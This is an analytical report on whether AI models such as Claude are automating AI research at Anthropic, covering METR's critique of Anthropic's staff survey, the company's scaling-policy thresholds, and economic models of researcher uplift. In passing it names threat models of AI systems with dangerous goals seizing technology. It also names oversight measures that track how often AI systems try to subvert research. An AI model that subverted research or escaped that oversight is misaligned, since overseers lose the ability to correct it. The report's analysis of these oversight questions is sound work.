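Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. If a program can score each attempt, an agent can try a thousand variations and keep the best, and developers can train the next model on the scores. Neither method works well without a score. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, illustrates the gap by saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

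*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) names parts of research that have no such score, including choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start again. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected what the agents wrote. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work. One round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing, only that it existed in the summer of 2026.

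Even a wide gap might not matter much for Anthropic, because a change to a model only has to work and doesn't have to be original, as a conference paper does. If a company can get most of its improvement from tasks with scores, Claude could greatly speed up that improvement without ever writing a publishable paper. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to explosive progress, but they say it remains to be seen whether open-ended research is on the critical path.

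Skills may also carry over from one kind of task to the other, as Amodei argued in February. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave Patel the same reason for thinking it unlikely that AI will excel at everything people put into a benchmark and still fall short outside it.

### Horowitz's four conditions

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter standard on the All-In Podcast in October. He named four conditions for a cycle in which models create better successors: the models must need less compute, train faster, become more capable, and sustain these gains from one generation to the next. "Zero of those four have been met," he said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). He pointed to heavier training demands and limited supplies of chips and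 electricity. In the partial Chinese transcript published by 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？*, he also said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told him not to expect normal supplies before the end of 2028.

Horowitz was describing a self-sustaining loop, so his verdict has little bearing on how much research Claude does now. Claude could do most of the work at Anthropic with all four conditions unmet. Even the loop doesn't require all four, because a company that can buy more chips can train a better successor that needs more compute than the last one. New models also regularly beat old ones, so the condition of stronger capabilities seems to be met already, unless Horowitz meant only successors that models had built on their own.

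### The charge of marketing

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in June that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". One reason for suspicion was that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before it published its essay, and investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion, as Scientific American noted. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so when Cherny says that it writes all his code, he is recommending his own product. SemiAnalysis estimated that in February Claude Code was already producing about 4% of all public code contributions on GitHub.

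Other critics suspect that Anthropic gains from fear of AI. Huxiu compares its proposal for a verifiable pause in AI development to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Huxiu argues that only the leading companies could afford verification, so a pause would protect their lead. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company that has the best model and wants everyone to slow down should stop using that model for frontier research, and that Anthropic had chosen to do the opposite. Giansiracusa didn't think the call to slow down was genuine either.

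Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more generous. He saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" about what Anthropic expects. Earlier writing by Clark, the essay's co-author, supports this reading. A month before, Clark had called his conclusion that AI research would be automated "a reluctant view", because its implications were so large that he felt dwarfed by them. Huxiu, despite its suspicion, also acknowledges that sincerity and profit can go together.

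A company about to sell shares will tend to publish its most impressive measure, describe it loosely on stage and leave out the measures that didn't change. That motive is a good reason to ask how Anthropic counts and to want outsiders to check, but it isn't evidence that the count is wrong. The stock market listing can't explain everything, since Amodei made his forecast about AI-written code in March 2025. Anthropic has also published things that a pure advertisement would omit, such as its warning that the eightfold rise in code overstates the real gain. Clark may sincerely believe his forecast and still be wrong about how research works.

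Exaggerating in a share filing is riskier for a company than exaggerating at a summit, because misleading statements in a filing can lead to lawsuits. Critics have interests too. Horowitz is an investor, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, which is why they recruited co-authors who disagreed with them.

Huxiu sensibly advises accepting that Claude has sped up Anthropic's work, treating the exact multiples with caution until someone outside the company has checked them, and regarding full self-improvement as a scenario rather than a fact.

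### What would count against this view

The most direct evidence against this view would be agents doing well at research that nobody can score automatically. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If the original authors began to accept many of the agents' papers, the argument from checkable work would be much weaker. The argument about compute would also weaken if agents could choose experiments that produced better results than experienced researchers get from the same number of chips.

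Mollick (2026) proposed a test that outsiders can apply. If AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies should release models and products more often. In June he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this but other labs were not. That fits the idea that coding agents speed up research, but it is weak evidence because a company can also release more often by buying more chips or shipping smaller improvements.

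A measured acceleration in the models' improvement would be harder to explain away, particularly if someone could separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips and staff. METR attempted this in November. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, Claude's programming has already sped up the models' improvement, even if people still make all the important choices.

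## The view that speed matters more than full automation

Some people think the speed of AI progress matters more than whether Claude automates AI research, because AI could make models improve much faster while people still chose every goal. Governments and safety teams need to know how long they have to prepare, and that depends more on the pace of progress than on who directs the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. They add that AI may speed up safety research less than other research, because safety is harder to measure.

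Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began to disagree over this in February 2026. Both thought that Anthropic's best model could not fully automate AI research, but METR doubted that this was enough to show the risk was low.

### Anthropic's case in February

In a section on automated research and development, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers what might happen if AI could do most of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, weapons or AI itself. One country might gain a lasting lead, AI systems with dangerous goals might take control of new technology, or AI progress might accelerate so much that many other risks arose at once. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low".

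Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate research and development in any key field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it understood AI research best. It considered the risk low for the time being because full automation was some way off.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer do much to support this. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. On another set, mostly scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.61, and a score below 0.6 would have shown that it did not match an entry-level researcher. The case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

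### The staff survey

The *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with Opus 4.6 a few days after Krieger spoke, describes a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements in its tools and scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

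Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

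The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice as much work done, and a few very large estimates raised the mean to 152%. In their comments, staff said the model had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and didn't know enough about the company's priorities to make trade-offs.

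These answers are compatible, because a tool can double a team's output without being able to do any one member's whole job. The model's abilities were also very uneven. In a test of speeding up low-level chip code, its best attempt, which used an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Yet Anthropic found that the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

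Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out an automated entry-level researcher was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

One significant problem was that the lowest probability anyone could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported the same 0 out of 16. A 40% chance is far too high to conclude that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

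METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, having run randomised trials comparing developers' estimates with measured results. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools. The same doubt applies to the productivity estimates, so the median of 100% is weak evidence that anyone's output had doubled.

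METR treated three other weaknesses as minor. The first was the small sample of 16 people. The second was the survey's framing. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The third was that Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. This could lower the number of worrying answers but never raise it, since nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had also misread the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of those conversations.

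METR argued that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could become massively faster with people still in charge of the overall direction. This criticism matters most for the question of automation, and it would apply even if the survey were perfect. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but marked itself "uncertain" on whether that was enough to consider the risk low.

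METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. It had tested the model and found it incapable of such research, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it published its assessment in February.

### Anthropic's response

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people thought the replacement unlikely and one hadn't answered.

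METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to describe the assumed scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had done. Neither correction addresses the argument about acceleration, which METR kept as a significant issue in its updated review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

Anthropic gave a partial defence on speed in its original report. It tracked how much extra compute an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, which would mean no dramatic acceleration had yet happened. But Anthropic had low confidence in this estimate and didn't make it central to its argument. By August, according to Webull, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

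### Replacing researchers and doubling the pace

Anthropic had in fact recognised the difference between replacing researchers and speeding up progress a year before the dispute. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes. It revised the thresholds twice more in early 2026:

| In force from | Threshold | What would cross it |
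|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI R&D-4 | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | AI R&D-5 | AI dramatically accelerates "effective scaling", the combined growth of compute and efficiency |
| 24 February 2026 | Automated R&D | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated R&D, clarified | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times their cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research |

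The survey was designed for AI R&D-4, so it asked about replacing a junior researcher. By the time the Risk Report came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a working test based on speed. The survey was still useful for ruling out full automation, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, but it was much less useful for the speed test.

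That test was also ambiguous, as Anthropic acknowledged. Its February wording could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. If it meant productivity, the median answer in Anthropic's own survey would already have met the threshold. In April Anthropic said that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve, and that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

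An example in the revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* helps to show how large a difference doubling the pace of progress makes. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute as before and becomes three times as efficient at using it. Its effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

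AI that helps with research doesn't directly supply more chips. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, doubling the overall pace would require the company to make three normal years of efficiency gains in one year. Researchers might have to become more than three times as productive to achieve that, because the extra work would compete for the same chips and the easiest improvements would run out sooner.

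Now imagine two companies that both start with ninefold growth and 100 researchers:

- At Company A, people choose every experiment, and AI carries the experiments out so quickly that efficiency improves 27-fold a year. The pace of progress has doubled. But AI cannot replace the researchers, because nobody else would know what to try.
- At Company B, AI can do everything the researchers do, for four times their cost, but no faster and with no better ideas. It could replace the entire staff, yet growth would stay at ninefold.

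Either company would cross the April policy's threshold. Company A would have looked safe under the argument Anthropic made in February, because its AI was far from full automation. But its models would be improving twice as fast as before, so everyone else would have half as long to prepare for each new capability.

Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling. A company that doubled its pace purely by buying chips or hiring people would not meet the condition. The baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Nobody can observe that directly, so applying the condition takes a good deal of judgement.

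### What to track besides code

The share of code that Claude writes reveals little about either condition, and it isn't among the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose. Six of the measures bear most directly on how much research AI does and how fast models improve:

| Measure | What it covers | Possible sign of more automation or faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of research work | Less time on coding, more on checking AI's work |
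| Use of compute | The share of chips that each research activity uses | More chips running AI models for internal work |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all AI research spending | A rising percentage |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting research priorities, approving training runs and releasing models | AI takes part in more of these decisions |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | AI may take more significant actions alone |
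| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a given test score | Large falls that continue year after year |

The record of high-stakes decisions comes closest to showing whether people still choose the goals. Compute efficiency is the only one of the six measures that directly tracks progress, and at Company A it would rise sharply while the record of decisions barely changed. METR similarly suggested that Anthropic track efficiency over time, as well as spending on the various inputs to research.

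Any of these measures could mislead on its own, so Chan and colleagues want companies to use several together. The capital share, for example, rises when AI takes over work from people, but also when a company buys more chips for an ordinary training run. They also propose surveys of staff productivity, which would share the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's survey unless companies designed them better.

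Several of the remaining measures concern oversight, because faster research produces more code, experiments and decisions for people to check. Companies would record how often AI-generated work has defects under different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research itself. It would be a serious warning if AI took part in more important decisions while its work became more defective, even if progress hadn't sped up. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect certain measures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

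### Whether speed alone soon reaches a limit

One objection is that speed without independent judgement soon reaches a limit, because the time people spend choosing experiments restricts the overall speedup, as does the time chips spend running them (Amdahl's law). Staff comments in the February survey support this objection, since the main weaknesses they described in the model were in managing ambiguous work and setting priorities. Chan and colleagues also expect that scarce compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could reduce any acceleration, though they think at least some acceleration is plausible.

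The limit matters less if it is above the pace that would cause concern. Suppose efficiency improves in proportion to the number of research projects a company completes. To triple that number, as the example above requires, the steps that AI can't speed up must take less than a third of the original time. If human decisions and waiting for chips take a quarter of each project, research can approach four times its old speed. If they take half, research can't reach twice its old speed, and the company won't double its overall pace unless compute grows faster.

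A speedup also doesn't have to keep growing to matter. A company that doubled its pace and then stayed there would make six years of progress in three. This is a good reply to the view that human control of research goals is reassuring in itself. It doesn't show that a company could double its pace, which depends largely on how much of the work consists of choosing and waiting. Chan and colleagues propose keeping records of researchers' time and compute use, which would help measure that.

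## How much faster coding speeds up research

By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half her time writing code could work at most twice as fast, even if the code took no time.

The other half of the job can also grow, as code review has at Anthropic. If a team spends five hours a week reviewing code and the amount of code rises eightfold, reading all of it with the same care would take 40 hours a week.

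In practice, people review a smaller share of code when AI speeds up writing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure wouldn't show slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

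Among AI developers, too, human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few very prolific users probably account for it.

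A company can loosen the review bottleneck by automating review or by accepting less scrutiny. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. That is impressive, because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the tool would still have missed the other two thirds.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

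In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. Researcher uplift is how many times faster all of a researcher's work would have to go to match the gain from using AI. Kwa assumed researchers spent half their time coding before AI agents arrived, which was roughly the median answer when he asked people. He also assumed, pessimistically, that AI helps only with code.

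His simplest model uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for production that needs two inputs. Research output equals the amount of code raised to the power 0.5, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 0.5. If code rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

That is more than the limit of 2 under Amdahl's law, although both calculations start from a researcher who spends half their time coding. They differ because Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code, while the Cobb-Douglas formula allows researchers to use more code per project once it takes less time to write. Someone who used to test three versions of an idea might test 20, or might build a tool that finds faulty data instead of checking the data by eye.

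Kwa has a good argument for allowing code to substitute for other research work. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers could at most double the number of projects they finished, and so at most double the amount of code they wrote. But Anthropic's code per person rose eightfold. Either the extra code is substituting for some of the other work, or a lot of it isn't contributing to research at all. Most of the disagreement about his estimate is over which is true.

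### Why the estimate barely moves

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since another left shoe is useless without a right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because a cook who runs short of one can use the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of 1. Nobody knows the right value for code and other research work, so Kwa tried a range.

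He used two equations. *M* is the code output multiple, *U* is researcher uplift, *g* is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding, *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and *σ* is the elasticity:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published *M* but not *g*. For each elasticity, the equations give the *g* that would produce eight times as much code, and then the uplift that results from that *g*. They assume that researchers divide their time as productively as possible, both before and after AI.

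| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The rows describe very different workplaces, but the uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. When the elasticity is below 1, extra code loses its value quickly, which lowers the uplift. But researchers would write eight times as much code despite its falling value only if coding had become extremely fast, and that leaves them more hours for everything else, which raises the uplift.

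In Kwa's approximation, the loss of value is proportional to (ln M)² ÷ 2 and the gain in free time is proportional to ln M, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two are equal when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. At a multiple of 8, they are 2.16 and 2.08, so the loss roughly cancels the gain. Anthropic's figure is close to 7.4 by coincidence.

He also used the eightfold figure to rule out very low elasticities. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding and produce 114 times as much code per hour of coding, which he found implausible. He considered 0.5 a reasonable minimum.

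The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa kept this at half for simplicity and wrote that a thorough analysis should vary it. In the simple model, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, the central estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### How much the extra lines are worth

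The calculation so far assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones. Kwa relaxed this assumption by dividing code into low-stakes code, such as a script that draws a chart, and high-stakes code, such as the program that runs a large experiment. He supposed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. In one version, researchers had divided their coding time equally between the two, and AI made them 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code but only 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. The uplift was then about 2.5, and it ranged from 2.3 to 2.7 across the divisions he considered plausible.

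Wordy code also inflates the multiple. The best measurement of AI's verbosity comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Among the ten developers with usable data, the code for tasks done with AI was about 1.83 times as long, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the multiple of 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

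Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise. Anthropic's code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and he had heard that the newer models weren't much wordier than the older ones. This is reasonable if people kept reading the code, but he admits that they won't trim code they have no time to read.

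Some of the new code may also do things that barely matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR had used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa argued that if a person chooses to spend an hour on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the tool should still be worth at least an hour of her ordinary work. But this holds only if people choose sensibly, and Kwa listed several reasons why they might not. One is that writing code with AI is fun, so some people may do more of it than their research needs.

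Nate Rush, a METR colleague of Kwa's who ran the 2025 trial with Joel Becker, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible, but he also thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single number. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Eight times the code would then amount to perhaps 2.5 times as much useful code, and at that point, he wrote, "the argument falls apart". In the simple model, 2.5 times the code gives an uplift of about 1.6.

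Rush was also concerned that the figure covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, many of whom build products. A product engineer who merges 20 times as much code raises the average without necessarily speeding up any research. Kwa didn't think this was a serious problem, though he agreed that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

Kwa concluded that the uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Rush's discounts are guesses, but so is the assumption that most of the new code is as good as the old. The eightfold figure can't settle the question, because a company could report it whether its researchers were very productive or it had a lot of unnecessary code.

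### What people say AI does for their work

Researchers' own estimates are an alternative to modeling the speedup. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, a model not then open to the public, with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some extra work of little value. Anthropic discounted the result somewhat, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

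Ryan Greenblatt was far more sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed, with low confidence, that the real uplift was about 1.55x. He pointed out that if the uplift were truly 4x, Anthropic would do equally well without any AI tools if every employee worked four hours for each hour they now work. If he came to believe the uplift was that large, he would expect coding to be fully automated in about 1.3 years instead of four.

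A larger survey suggests that people can overestimate how much AI helps when they judge it by speed. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question.

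METR illustrates the difference between speed and value with an academic who spends a tenth of her working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if she uses no AI for the rest of the week, she has done work that would once have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But she would never have spent three weeks making that website by hand, and her research is hardly any further along. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about speed. If the gap between speed and value were the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a reported 4x gain in speed would correspond to a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

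The answers on value may be too high as well. METR examined the seven people who put their gains at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. This may be because they knew more about how badly people judge such gains, or because their work suits AI less. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

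In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR estimated how much time Claude Code saved seven of its technical staff, using transcripts of their work in January. The estimated time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, but only for tasks on which the staff had chosen to use the agent. The paper's author regards these estimates as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

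### Why the trials stopped working

Randomised trials don't rely on self-reports, and METR's trial of early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust such reports. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. According to Fortune, the slowdown surprised METR's researchers as well as the developers. The trial's data end in June 2025, when coding agents were new, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

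METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Neither result was clearly different from no effect. More importantly, METR no longer believed the trial's design could measure the effect properly.

The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that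 AI helped most, so METR considers the results a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up developers.

The time developers spend on each task also became harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another until it finishes has no obvious number of hours to report for either. This would be a bigger problem at Anthropic, where some people run dozens of agents at once.

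### From more code to finished software

Studies of developers' output avoid both problems, but they have to choose what to count. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months for developers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

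Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. After developers started using AI, output rose by 44% in newer code but only about 12% in code from before 2022, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But He and colleagues couldn't tell how much the added code accomplished.

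The researchers consider their result of 1.46 an upper bound for ordinary firms, because the company they studied paid for unlimited use of AI tools and actively encouraged it. Conditions at Anthropic are even more favourable, because its staff build Claude Code, can use models before anyone else and work with company code that dates back only to 2021. So 1.46 is not an upper bound for Anthropic.

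*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected developers' output, from lines of code to released software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, changed about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) rose by only 30%.

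If an eightfold rise in lines of code shrank at the same rate before reaching finished products, it would yield only about 1.2 times as many products. That is probably too pessimistic for research. A release count ignores how much is in each release. Developers also have to satisfy users before shipping, whereas an experiment is finished when it gives a clear result. Most of the data come from 2025, before the models that Anthropic used in the spring of 2026. But research also has slow stages, such as waiting for chips and working out what a result means.

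Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which is half of Kwa's minimum. They based this on autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code, and they describe their model as highly stylised. On their figures, even unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by less than 60% if AI did nothing else. Coding agents did better than that because they also help with later stages, for example by preparing pull requests.

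The lower elasticity wouldn't by itself bring Kwa's estimate below 2. In his equations, an elasticity of 0.25 and eight times the code still give an uplift of about 2.5, though researchers would have to be spending less than 2% of their time coding. Demirer and colleagues find a much smaller final gain because the work passes through five more stages after the code is written, and some of the gain disappears at each one. Kwa models only one such step, between code and everything else, but research at Anthropic probably has more. A researcher has to check the code, run it, interpret the output and persuade colleagues, and AI helps with some of those steps more than others.

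### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 in the spring of 2026 would fit most of this evidence. AI didn't necessarily improve 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute, and faster researchers still have to share the same chips.

Kwa used a formula from Greenblatt to allow for this:

speed of research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

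Here, labour means researcher uplift, and compute means the computing power available for experiments, relative to before. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of about 3.5.

Greenblatt meant the formula to cover only improvements in algorithms and other software. In Redwood Research's post, he attributed about two thirds of AI progress to those improvements and about one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't make any larger. An uplift of 2.83 would therefore speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.5 (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓), and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa compared his figure of 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for dangerous acceleration, but that threshold concerns the pace of overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison. If better software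 accounted for only half of progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 7.

Anthropic's own estimate was much higher. It wrote that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it was observing, or about 40 if it was observing 4. Greenblatt thought this was far too high. In his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. He asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let someone outside the company review it, because a company that expects doubling to take an uplift of 40 would be slow to notice if progress had already doubled at 5.

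Greenblatt's exponents are also uncertain. He considered it somewhat plausible that the exponent for labour was as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With those exponents, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 or 1.7. With his central exponent, an uplift of 1.5 to 2.5, the range that best fits the spring evidence, gives a speedup of about 1.2 to 1.4, well short of doubling.

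Kwa didn't find figures of this size reassuring, because compute was growing too. He put its growth at about threefold a year, which in the formula makes research 1.6 times as fast each year without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. By his reckoning, only a twofold speedup would count towards Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold excludes growth from buying chips.

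### Forty-five times the code

The company's figure for the third quarter of 2026, more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, appeared after Kwa's note. Putting 45 into his equations, and the results into Greenblatt's formula for overall progress, gives a much wider range:

| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
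| 0.5 | 550 times | 4% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 116 times | 19% | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 27 times | 84% | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 23 times | 96% | 12 | 3.0 |

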